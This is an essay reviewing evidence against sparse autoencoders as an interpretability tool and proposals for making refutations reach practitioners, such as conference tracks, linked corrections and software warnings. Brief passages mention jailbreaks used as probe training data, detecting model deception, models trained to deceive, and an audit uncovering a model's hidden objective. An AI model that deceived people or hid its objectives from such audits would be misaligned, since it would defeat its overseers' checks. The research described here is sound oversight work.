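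But none of this shows that careless groups outcompete careful ones, and the model's prediction that standards fall over time looks wrong. Nauta and colleagues found that the evaluation of new methods was slowly improving up to 2020, and in the newer sample of 617 papers, 56% reported experiments on faithfulness. The model also fits inventors of methods better than users in medicine, whose careers depend on what they discover about a disease and for whom the map may be one figure among many. To test the model directly, researchers could follow research groups for about a decade and see whether those that check their explanations publish less and train fewer future group leaders.

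## Did alignment researchers respond faster to negative results on sparse autoencoders?

Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, published evidence against a method they had helped to build, which should be rare if careers depend on convincing results. The method was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a few active features out of many thousands, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. The first successes with language models came in autumn 2023. By March 2025, Google DeepMind had published its own negative results and cut back its research on SAEs, but other researchers continued to work on them.

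### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it turns every token into a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 numbers. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model has to store more concepts than it has numbers. The hypothesis holds that each concept has its own direction, meaning a pattern across the whole list, and that only a few concepts are active at once.

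An SAE tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list z, and its decoder uses z to rebuild the activation:

z = φ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here φ is a non-linear function such as the ReLU. Each number in z is the value of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

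The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. The second is the sum of the feature values. Minimizing it pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of that push. Some versions enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK, for example, keeps the K largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. In the main experiments of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), an SAE for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 features, about 160 of them active for each token.

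Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and an SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both are exact, but the sparsity penalty is 7λ for the first solution and 5λ for the second, so training favours the single feature. If the model uses the direction (0.6, 0.8) to represent the Golden Gate Bridge, the SAE has found it. But the loss doesn't measure what a feature means or what the model does with the activation afterwards, so the method depends on the assumption that the sparsest description is the true one.

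To label a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and usually ask a language model to describe what the texts have in common. Another language model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the feature. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's automatic interpretability score. Researchers can also steer a model by setting a feature to a high value and passing the altered activation to the next layer.

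### Why alignment researchers invested

The standard tool for finding a concept inside a model is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. Someone has to choose the concept in advance and label examples of it. An SAE needs no labels, so it might reveal something that nobody thought to look for, such as a sign that the model is deceiving its user. According to Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, many people saw SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety". This would require a complete and accurate list of what a model represents, which people could then check for danger.

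Some of the early work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was supported by funders of AI safety research. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) thank the Long Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. A month after that paper, in October 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported features for Arabic text, DNA sequences and the like in a one-layer model. In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and used a feature to make a chatbot mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer. OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4, and in August 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs.

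Researchers mostly judged these SAEs by how well they rebuilt activations and how interpretable their features looked. Neither measure shows that the features are the concepts the model uses. In May 2024, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda) proposed comparing SAE features with directions found from labelled data, on a task where people know which facts matter. Two negative results on practical tasks followed that autumn. In one, SAE features were worse than single neurons at separating facts about geography. In the other, they were less effective than simpler methods at removing a model's knowledge of biological weapons.

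### 500 concepts

In January 2025 Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with simpler methods at two layers in each of two Gemma models. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the descriptions of existing SAE features. One task was to detect whether a text contained the concept. The other was to steer the model so that it worked the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The total was the harmonic mean:

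score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A zero on any of the three makes the total zero, so a model that just repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" gets nothing.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by finetuning, or training the model further on examples. For detection, the best methods included one that subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. SAEs were not competitive on either task. Wu and colleagues had a stake in the comparison, because their paper also introduced a competing method that did well on both tasks.

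Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this somewhat underrated SAEs. They relabelled Gemma Scope's features by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches among the features that seemed able to influence the output, and chose a steering strength for each. These features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes relatively little compute, but still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting slightly unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

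Their result shows that bad labels explain part of the failure. It is weaker evidence that SAEs are a good way to steer, because the new labels require data that people have already tagged, and SAEs were attractive because they don't need tagged data. The comparison with LoRA is also loose, since the two scores were measured on different concepts.

### 113 probing tasks

In February 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* whether SAEs help to detect concepts when data are scarce or poor. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each SAE probe, they trained a classifier on the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average values differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five ordinary methods that used the activations directly, including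 logistic regression, the usual linear probe.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a practitioner would do better with SAE probes among the available methods. They simulated someone who chooses a method using validation data before seeing the test results, because picking the best of many SAE probes by their test results would have made SAEs look good by luck. Under normal conditions, the simulated practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

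They then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class up to 19 times as common as the other, or giving up to half of the examples random wrong labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting, and they often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. In French, the feature's AUC fell to 0.64 because it responded to the English words and not to the idea.

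Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset in October 2024. Their probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. But the share fell to 8.7% once the baselines also had a suitable way to use the whole text, so most of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

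Kantamneni and colleagues concede that probing may be a poor test of SAEs, because even an SAE that had found all of a model's true concepts might improve probes only a little.

### SAEs trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the idea of the 2018 randomisation tests to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of them with random weights. A random model has learned nothing about language, so its features should be much harder to interpret.

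In the larger models, the automatic interpretability scores for trained and random models often overlapped, as did several measures of how well the SAEs rebuilt the activations. The scores fell to chance only in a control where the model received fresh random numbers every time a word appeared. This suggests that SAEs can score well on a random network because it still gives the same word similar activations each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "bridge", and a language model will describe it accurately.

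Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models in how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features at later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In random models, features at later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens. The result is therefore a criticism of the scores, not proof that SAEs find nothing. The paper's title was changed to match this conclusion from the earlier *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

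### Google DeepMind's test and decision

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had invested heavily in SAEs. In March 2025 they published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, an informal post about work they did not consider suitable for a paper. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, SAEs should already enable something that simpler tools did not.

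Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a user wants to do harm. The training data mixed harmful requests with harmless ones, and some of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's safety training. The final test used datasets and jailbreaks that were not in the training data. It also included requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. They expected a probe built on a few SAE features to do well on this test because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

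An ordinary linear probe handled new data better than probes built on SAE features. It scored an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and more than 0.999 on the new data. No single SAE feature could fit the training data, and a probe with about 20 features fitted it but did much worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also scored 0.048 lower on the new data when they used activations rebuilt by the SAEs instead of the originals, so the SAEs had lost some of the relevant information.

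The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. While preparing the data, Smith and colleagues noticed an SAE feature that responded to question marks, and found that only the harmless requests contained questions. They removed this and similar clues before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

They decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment" and turn to other topics, such as comparing models and studying models trained to deceive. They considered their own results too weak to justify this alone, and also relied on the findings of Kantamneni, Wu and their colleagues, known faults in SAEs, and the difficulty of finding convincing successes. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but did not advise everyone to stop working on them.

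In the online discussion, Marks objected that the experiment did not test what SAEs are supposed to do. Marks argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a probe on a few of those concepts might not work better in new situations than an ordinary probe. A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, and that such a large gap meant the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Marks accepted that people who had hoped for a complete list of a model's concepts probably needed to change their minds.

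Both points are reasonable. The experiment is weak evidence about whether SAE features match a model's concepts, but good evidence that a linear probe is the better tool for this job.

### Partly random SAEs

In early 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores show that an SAE has learned anything. They began with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, so they could check the results against the true directions, which are unknown for real models. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all among the most common ones.

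TopK was the exception and recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while the other types found almost none. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features leaves less room for wrong solutions.

They then trained SAEs on real language models with some parts fixed at random values. In the "frozen decoder" version, every feature kept a random direction. In the "frozen encoder" version, random weights determined which activations each feature responded to. In the "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point had to stay at or above 0.8. A similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles.

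The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The table shows other scores for one type of SAE, called BatchTopK, on Gemma-2-2B. "Probing" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single feature. "Editing" measures whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, without also changing its answer for the language Parisians speak.

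| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

TopK had no advantage here. Its partly random versions also performed nearly as well as the fully trained one, so its success on artificial data did not carry over to real models.

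The paper's summary overstates how closely partly random SAEs match the trained one, because it uses a different partly random SAE for each test. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one. Across several layers and models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training usually helps, but the gain is small. On probing, where random guessing would score 0.50, the frozen decoder scored 0.19 above chance and the trained SAE 0.22 above.

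The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point u has the form

v = 0.8u + 0.6w

where w can be any direction at right angles to u. With 2,304 dimensions, almost every concept is nearly at right angles to a random starting point, so a soft-frozen feature can still learn to point towards a concept with a similarity of about 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces that figure to about 0.3, editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64.

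The frozen decoder and frozen encoder are stricter baselines, and their results show that a good score does not prove that an SAE has found a model's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method.

### Can the benchmarks tell a good SAE from a bad one?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of the measures in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. Chanin repeated each measure with different random seeds, tracked its scores as SAEs trained, and checked three of them on artificial data with known features.

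Two measures failed badly. Both test whether removing a few features affects one concept without affecting others. At some settings, their scores fell during training, which would mean an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. One also ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones.

The most reliable measure used the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, so the best available way to compare SAEs now relies on data from a negative result. But even this measure did not reliably distinguish similar versions of the same design, so developers who compare small design changes may often pick a winner by chance.

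Noise also affects the comparison between trained and frozen SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues used the older probing measure, which has only five datasets. Chanin estimates that two single runs must differ by about 0.035 on this measure before the difference is reliable. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder was 0.029. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three runs, which makes smaller gaps detectable, but this one was still not statistically significant, so it leaves open whether training helps.

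### Are SAEs better at finding unknown concepts?

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) defend SAEs by arguing that they succeeded in tasks where people did not know which concept they were looking for. The failed tests used SAEs to detect, produce or remove a concept that people had already named. Simpler methods are good at this, and an SAE starts at a disadvantage because it loses some information when it rebuilds the activation.

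In one success, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines and picked the features that best predicted how many readers engaged with them. A language model turned these features into hypotheses, such as that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than rival methods, including asking a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

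The other comes from Anthropic, where Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied in March 2025 how a model completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They used close relatives of SAEs, which Peng and colleagues group with SAEs. A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model had written any of the second line, and "rabbit" became that line's last word. Changing the features confirmed that the model had planned its rhyme. Researchers could not easily have trained a probe for this without first suspecting that the model was planning.

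Peng and colleagues also point out that errors matter less in discovery. A feature that misses some headlines about protests is a bad detector of protests, but it can still lead researchers to the hypothesis that such headlines attract readers. They can then test this on the headlines without the SAE.

The distinction fits most of the evidence, including DeepMind's experience with question marks. But Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new tasks. Simple methods can also compete with SAEs at discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to discover that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset are mislabelled, and that in another dataset AI-written text ended in a full stop more often than human-written text. They then used logistic regression to find both problems. Marks mentions that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning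 was a good alternative to SAEs in an exercise where researchers had to uncover a model's hidden objective.

The headline study compared SAEs with rival methods, and SAEs did better. However, its first author is also a lead author of the defence, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Repeating the study with one of the partly random SAEs would also help. If random directions produced equally good hypotheses, the success would be due to the size of the list and the checks that follow, rather than anything the SAE had learned.

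Even if Peng and colleagues are right, they are defending a more modest use of SAEs than researchers originally hoped for. A tool for finding concepts worth checking is useful, but it cannot show that a model contains nothing dangerous. Peng and colleagues do not claim that it can, and the DeepMind team had already said that SAEs looked most promising for discovery.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
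|---|---|
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues report interpretable features in language models |
| October 2023 | Anthropic reports similar results for a one-layer model |
| May 2024 | Anthropic applies SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet |
| September and October 2024 | Two papers report that SAEs fail to help with practical tasks |
| January 2025 | Wu and colleagues and Heap and colleagues publish their tests |
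| February 2025 | Kantamneni and colleagues report on 113 probing tasks |
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind cuts back fundamental SAE research; Anthropic publishes the rhyming study |
| Early 2026 | Korznikov and colleagues test partly random SAEs |
| May 2026 | Chanin examines the benchmarks; Jørgensen and Hansen defend steering |
| July 2026 | Peng and colleagues present their defence at a leading machine learning conference |

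### Comparison with saliency maps

Large tests of sparse autoencoders against simple baselines came about 16 months after the method's first successes. The randomisation tests of guided backpropagation and the impossibility theorem for SHAP took years longer to appear, but critics tested integrated gradients after a slightly shorter gap.

The developers of SAEs also used a null baseline from the start. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared a trained one-layer model with one with random weights and found a clear gap between their interpretability scores. Heap and colleagues saw a similar gap in small models, but it narrowed as the models grew. The early test was a good idea, but its reassuring result did not hold for the larger models people most wanted to understand.

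Researchers could have run some of the other tests earlier. One commenter on DeepMind's post recalled a 2023 project in which linear probes were very good at classification, and simple differences between average activations were good at both classification and steering. The results appeared only as a figure in another paper, and the project did not include SAEs.

People who had built SAEs ran many of the critical tests. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who worked with Kantamneni, had helped to develop popular types of SAE and also signed DeepMind's post. Korznikov and Galichin had proposed their own type in 2025, and Chanin had helped to create SAEBench. By contrast, two inventors of integrated gradients responded to the 2018 tests by defending their method. The contrast is only partial, because Been Kim, who worked on the 2018 tests, had also helped to develop SmoothGrad.

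DeepMind announced its decision within three months of the first large negative results. No laboratory is known to have announced a similar change in its research on attribution methods. But one laboratory's decision doesn't show how the whole field responded, and DeepMind itself kept working with SAEs. Later in 2025 it published a technical paper on Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its public collection. All six authors had signed the March post. Nanda also co-wrote a December 2025 paper on using SAEs to analyse data.

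Elsewhere, researchers were still publishing papers on improving, testing and defending SAEs in 2026. These papers don't show whether SAE work takes up a smaller share of interpretability research than before.

SAE developers should be compared with specialists in attribution methods, some of whom also accepted criticism quickly, rather than with the doctors and brain researchers who still use guided backpropagation. SAEs are only beginning to reach other fields. Biologists have applied them to models of proteins and genomes, and Peng and colleagues recommend them for studying medical records, court hearings and political speeches. Alignment researchers published evidence against their own method unusually quickly, but it is too early to know whether users in these fields will respond faster than users of saliency maps did.

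## How could a refutation reach the people who use the method?

By the end of 2018, machine learning researchers had strong evidence that guided backpropagation largely redraws the input image, but some heart and brain researchers were still using it in 2026. A refutation could reach them through the papers they read or the software they run. Researchers have proposed several ways to make this happen and tried a few, but have seldom measured whether they work.

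### A conference track for refutations

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences rather than in journals. A journal has permanent editors who can print a critical comment, attach a correction to a paper or retract it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that the largest machine learning conferences generally do none of these things. Only the authors can withdraw an accepted paper, and they rarely do, even when they admit a mistake.

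Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that stricter reviewing before publication could solve the problem. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, a tenfold increase in less than a decade. Its unpaid reviewers have a few weeks to check them, but finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes much longer.

A known error can stay hidden from the people who use a method. Researchers have cited Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for turning documents into lists of numbers, nearly 14,000 times. One of its two inventors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but a reader would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet. In another case, a researcher noticed that a new training algorithm had been tested against a badly tuned version of the standard one. The researcher reported this only on Twitter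 because they believed the field would not value a paper about it.

The proposal's own co-authors wrote the refutation in three of the five disputes it describes at greatest length, so these examples do not come from neutral observers. Schaeffer and colleagues also admit that they rely partly on anecdotes, because there is little peer-reviewed evidence about criticism after publication.

One proposal is for the large conferences to create a separate track for criticism of earlier papers, including the critics' own. Reviewers would accept a submission only if they could verify its evidence and it challenged something central, such as a paper's main claim or a key assumption. They would reject quarrels about minor details or about who deserves credit. The criticism would have to concern the research, not the people who did it, and refutations of influential work would count for more. The criticised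 researchers could reply and might take part in the review, and the conference would link the refutation to the original paper.

A separate track for refutations would address the publishing incentives that favour new methods. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, reviewers of ordinary submissions are often indifferent to the work under attack, and a few have ties to it. Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, similarly complains in a blog post prompted by a rejection that most reviewers misunderstand the importance of falsification and judge papers that challenge existing work by the wrong criterion.

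The only published objections to the track appear to be those in the proposal itself. One is that conferences already accept important refutations. For instance, an award-winning 2021 paper showed that many algorithms for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) were not the improvements that earlier papers had claimed. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that some of the earlier papers were six years old by then, and the field had already lost a lot of time.

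For attribution methods, this objection is stronger than they allow. Adebayo and colleagues presented their tests at NeurIPS in 2018, and Nie and colleagues presented their proof at ICML the same year. Both are leading machine learning conferences, so the critiques already had the prestige and visibility that the track is supposed to provide. They still failed to reach many people in medicine, who have little reason to follow such conferences.

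Another objection is that the track could attract petty or hostile submissions, or coordinated campaigns against researchers whose papers are highly cited. Refutations can also be wrong. In one recent case, critics said that a defence against manipulated images was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues think strict review and a right of reply would reduce these risks. But strict review needs qualified reviewers, who are already scarce, and criticised researchers who take part in the review could use it to delay publication.

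### Venues for negative results

No major machine learning conference appears to have adopted such a track by December 2026. NeurIPS published Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal as a position paper and included it in a 2025 panel, *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*. Other conferences have changed their rules for different reasons. ICML acted in 2026 against researchers who submit many slight variations on the same theme, and ICLR announced new policies for 2027 on co-authorship, reviewing duties and the use of AI.

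The closest thing to a refutations track is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 as an invitation to repeat published experiments. It becomes an official track at NeurIPS in Sydney, from 6 to 13 December 2026. In the announcement, *MLRC 2026*, NeurIPS acknowledges that the field's usual standard of novelty does not reward this work, and promises to value a careful failure to reproduce a result as much as a confirmation.

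NeurIPS's track for reproducibility papers is unsuitable for the methods that critics tested in 2018. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires submissions to concern work published in leading machine learning venues from 2025 onwards, which excludes the papers that introduced guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and SHAP. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must first accept each reproducibility paper, and these papers do not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings.

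Testing reproducibility also misses some faults. Anyone who runs guided backpropagation on the same network and photograph will get the same sharp picture, but it is a mistake to treat that picture as an explanation of the prediction. Schaeffer and colleagues chose the name "Refutations and Critiques" so that their track would cover cases like this, in which the results can be reproduced but don't support the conclusions. The NeurIPS track could cover some of these cases, because it also accepts studies of whether a claim holds in new settings.

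Specialised venues may attract few readers. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a critique in *Distill*, a respected online journal, that has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. The venue may not be the reason, since critiques in prominent journals also receive few citations.

AI is making negative results much easier to produce. In July and August 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran a challenge in which participants used coding agents to check the claims of papers accepted at ICML. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one confirmed claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or disputed claim in 23%.

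The organisers' page, ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 applicants and $4,000 in prizes. That comes to at most

(750 × $20 + $4,000) / 2,226 ≈ $8.50 per paper

excluding participants' time and whatever they paid for their agents. But independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, more than a tenth of the total, and some of the tests were much smaller than the original experiments. A flood of cheap refutations would do harm if many were wrong, because the original researchers could not answer them all.

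Researchers in statistics face a similar gap. Li (2025), in *A Case for a "Refutations and Critiques" Track in Statistics Journals*, describes errors in the proofs of two published papers and suggests a track for such criticism on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before review. One of the proofs assumes that if two lists of numbers are both very large, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products must also give a large number. It need not:

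(1000, 0) · (0, 1000) = 1000 × 0 + 0 × 1000 = 0

A page is enough to explain a mistake like this, but few journals would accept that page as new research. A track for such criticisms would take less work to run on a preprint server than at a conference, but someone would still have to check them.

### Does it matter who publishes the contradiction?

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that a refutation carries more weight when the conference that accepted the original paper also publishes the criticism. Eriksson and Simpson (2013) tested a similar idea about journals in *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*.

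In the first study, 96 American users of Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, imagined seeing a video about a remarkable finding from a prestigious journal, sharing it with friends, and then coming across a report by unknown researchers that contradicted the finding. Each person read four versions of this story and rated the chance that the original finding was correct. The report appeared either in the same journal or in a low-ranked online journal, and the original researchers either conceded that it invalidated their finding or said nothing.

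The second study, with 182 people, no longer described the first journal as prestigious or the critics as unknown. The table shows the average ratings in per cent.

| Contradiction appeared in | Original researchers | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different journal | Said nothing | 78.9 | 58.6 |
| The same journal | Said nothing | 50.3 | 41.3 |
| A different journal | Conceded | 41.6 | 20.8 |
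| The same journal | Conceded | 16.4 | 13.9 |

The gap between 78.9 and 16.4 therefore comes from comparing two versions of a story, and nobody's belief fell by that much over time. In both studies, a concession by the original researchers had a larger effect than publication in the same journal.

The comparison between journals has a weakness. In the first study, the other journal was low-ranked. In the second, participants learned that the original journal had rejected the report before another accepted it. A sensible reader would take the rejection as a sign that the criticism was weak, so that study does not isolate the effect of where the report appeared.

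The third study was more realistic. Its 73 participants had at least a master's degree in a social science, and each saw only one version. They read about a real finding that Americans greatly underestimate wealth inequality, and on average rated it 73.6% likely to be valid. After they learned that other researchers had contradicted it, the rating fell by 20.9 points if the contradiction was in the same journal and by 8.7 points if it was in a lower-ranked one. When they then read a summary of both studies' methods and results, the rating fell by another 10.9 points in the same-journal group and 14.2 points in the lower-ranked group, a difference that could easily have been chance.

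A summary of the evidence therefore helped regardless of where the refutation was published. Eriksson and Simpson wrote this refutation themselves, and the original researchers publicly disputed it, so lower ratings were not necessarily more accurate.

All three studies measured what people believed a few minutes after reading a short text. None of the participants had built a career on the finding or used it in their work. Studies of real citations are less encouraging. Critical letters usually appear in the same journal as the papers they criticise, but Chen and colleagues found no sign that the letters changed how often researchers cited those papers.

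Eriksson and Simpson conclude that the journal that published a finding should also consider contradictory evidence, and that new journals for replications are not enough. Their results also suggest that it would help if researchers conceded their mistakes more often. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a 2020 series of workshops, Machine Learning Retrospectives, that invited researchers to correct their own earlier papers. Such invitations take very little effort. But researchers may admit small faults to protect a large claim, or give in to pressure when their original finding was right.

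### Corrections attached to the paper

People who come across a paper but not its critique could learn of the critique from a link on the paper's web page. This would reduce citation bias when researchers don't know about the contradictory evidence, but not when they know about it and leave it out.

*Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) argues that scientific publishing has no good way to handle ordinary mistakes. A journal can retract the whole paper or print a short correction, which people who cite the paper later may not notice. Software developers release a new version and list what has changed. Papers could be updated the same way, so that readers would see which section had changed and why.

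Nobody appears to have measured how well linked corrections work. Retracted papers lose most of their citations, but a retraction is a far more serious step than a link to a critique. Many users may also never see the link, because they cite a paper from a saved copy or learn about guided backpropagation from a software manual without opening the paper.

Linking a paper to its critiques would take little work, but someone must decide which critiques deserve a link. Rivals could make sound papers look disputed if anyone could add one, and many of the original authors would refuse if they had to approve it. The label "refuted" alone would be wrong for integrated gradients, which failed one version of the randomisation test and passed another. A useful label would name the test, the type of network and the result.

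### Warnings and defaults in software

A warning in a software package would reach people who don't read papers about attribution methods. It would also address the best-supported cause of continued use, which is that software makes some methods the easy choice. For example, when someone runs guided backpropagation on an image classifier with ReLUs, the package could warn that the resulting map may barely depend on the layers that make the decision, and suggest Grad-CAM instead.

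Nobody appears to have tested such a warning. Many brain researchers left the available statistical corrections switched off, so it may be better to change the default.

Hospitals have faced the same problem with unnecessary tests. When a doctor admits a patient, the computer system may show a standard list of tests with some already ticked. In *Beyond implementation*, Advani and McKay (2023) discuss urine cultures, which often detect harmless bacteria in patients without symptoms and can lead to needless antibiotics. If doctors order too many cultures mainly because the box is already ticked, the hospital should untick it. Advani and McKay do not report how much this change reduces testing.

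The first example in an attribution package's manual can have much the same effect as a pre-ticked box. The developers could replace that example, move a doubtful method to a separate part of the package, or require users to confirm that they want it. This would take a few hours of work for each method, plus keeping up with new research. But developers who had invented a rival method could use warnings to steer users towards it, and people who see too many warnings tend to ignore them all. Published criteria for adding and removing warnings would help with both problems.

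A package's developers could also test whether its warning works by showing it to a random half of consenting users and counting how many in each half switch to another method. With about 200 users in each half, they would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 10% to 20% in the share who switch, at the usual 5% significance level.

### Strategies from medicine

Medical researchers have studied how to stop an established practice, but rigorous trials have identified only a few effective strategies, according to Norton and Chambers (2020). Their paper, *Unpacking the complexities of de-implementing inappropriate health interventions*, mostly offers distinctions that help to choose a strategy.

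A health system can remove a treatment completely, replace it with a better one, reduce how often or how intensively doctors use it, or restrict it to certain patients or settings. Similar options exist for interpretability methods. Removing SHAP from a package would be excessive because it has legitimate uses. It would make more sense to restrict it, for example by advising against using it to predict what would happen if a feature changed. For guided backpropagation on ordinary image classifiers, replacement is feasible because Grad-CAM is often in the same package.

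Norton and Chambers also argue that a strategy should match the obstacle. Training may help if doctors lack a skill, but it won't help if they order a test because they fear a lawsuit or because the hospital earns money from the test. Similarly, a better manual would not stop a company from using a doubtful attribution method if a client insists on a heat map. The company would need either a different product or a client who understands the problem.

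Stopping a practice can have unwanted effects. Doctors who give up one unnecessary treatment may compensate with another. Similarly, people who give up guided backpropagation may switch to guided Grad-CAM, which failed the same tests. Advani and McKay advise hospitals to keep monitoring after a practice has stopped and to watch for workarounds. For attribution methods, that would mean recording what people switch to as well as whether they stop.

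### Forum posts in alignment research

Alignment researchers often publish results as informal posts on public forums. Google DeepMind did this with its negative results on sparse autoencoders, which might otherwise have gone unpublished. A post doesn't have to be novel or get a reviewer's approval, so researchers are under less pressure to publish only successes. Writing one also takes almost no work beyond the research itself.

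Criticism can be published just as quickly. Marks's objection and the DeepMind team's reply appeared with the post, so readers could see both sides in one place. This is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues want from linked refutations.

But they also describe the dangers of informal debate, which they call "digital frontier justice". No independent expert has to check a post, the result can depend on who has more followers, and arguments turn personal. Researchers who do not use the forum may never hear about the debate. A well-known laboratory could also damage a competitor's method with a weak experiment, or publish some of its own negative results and withhold the embarrassing ones.

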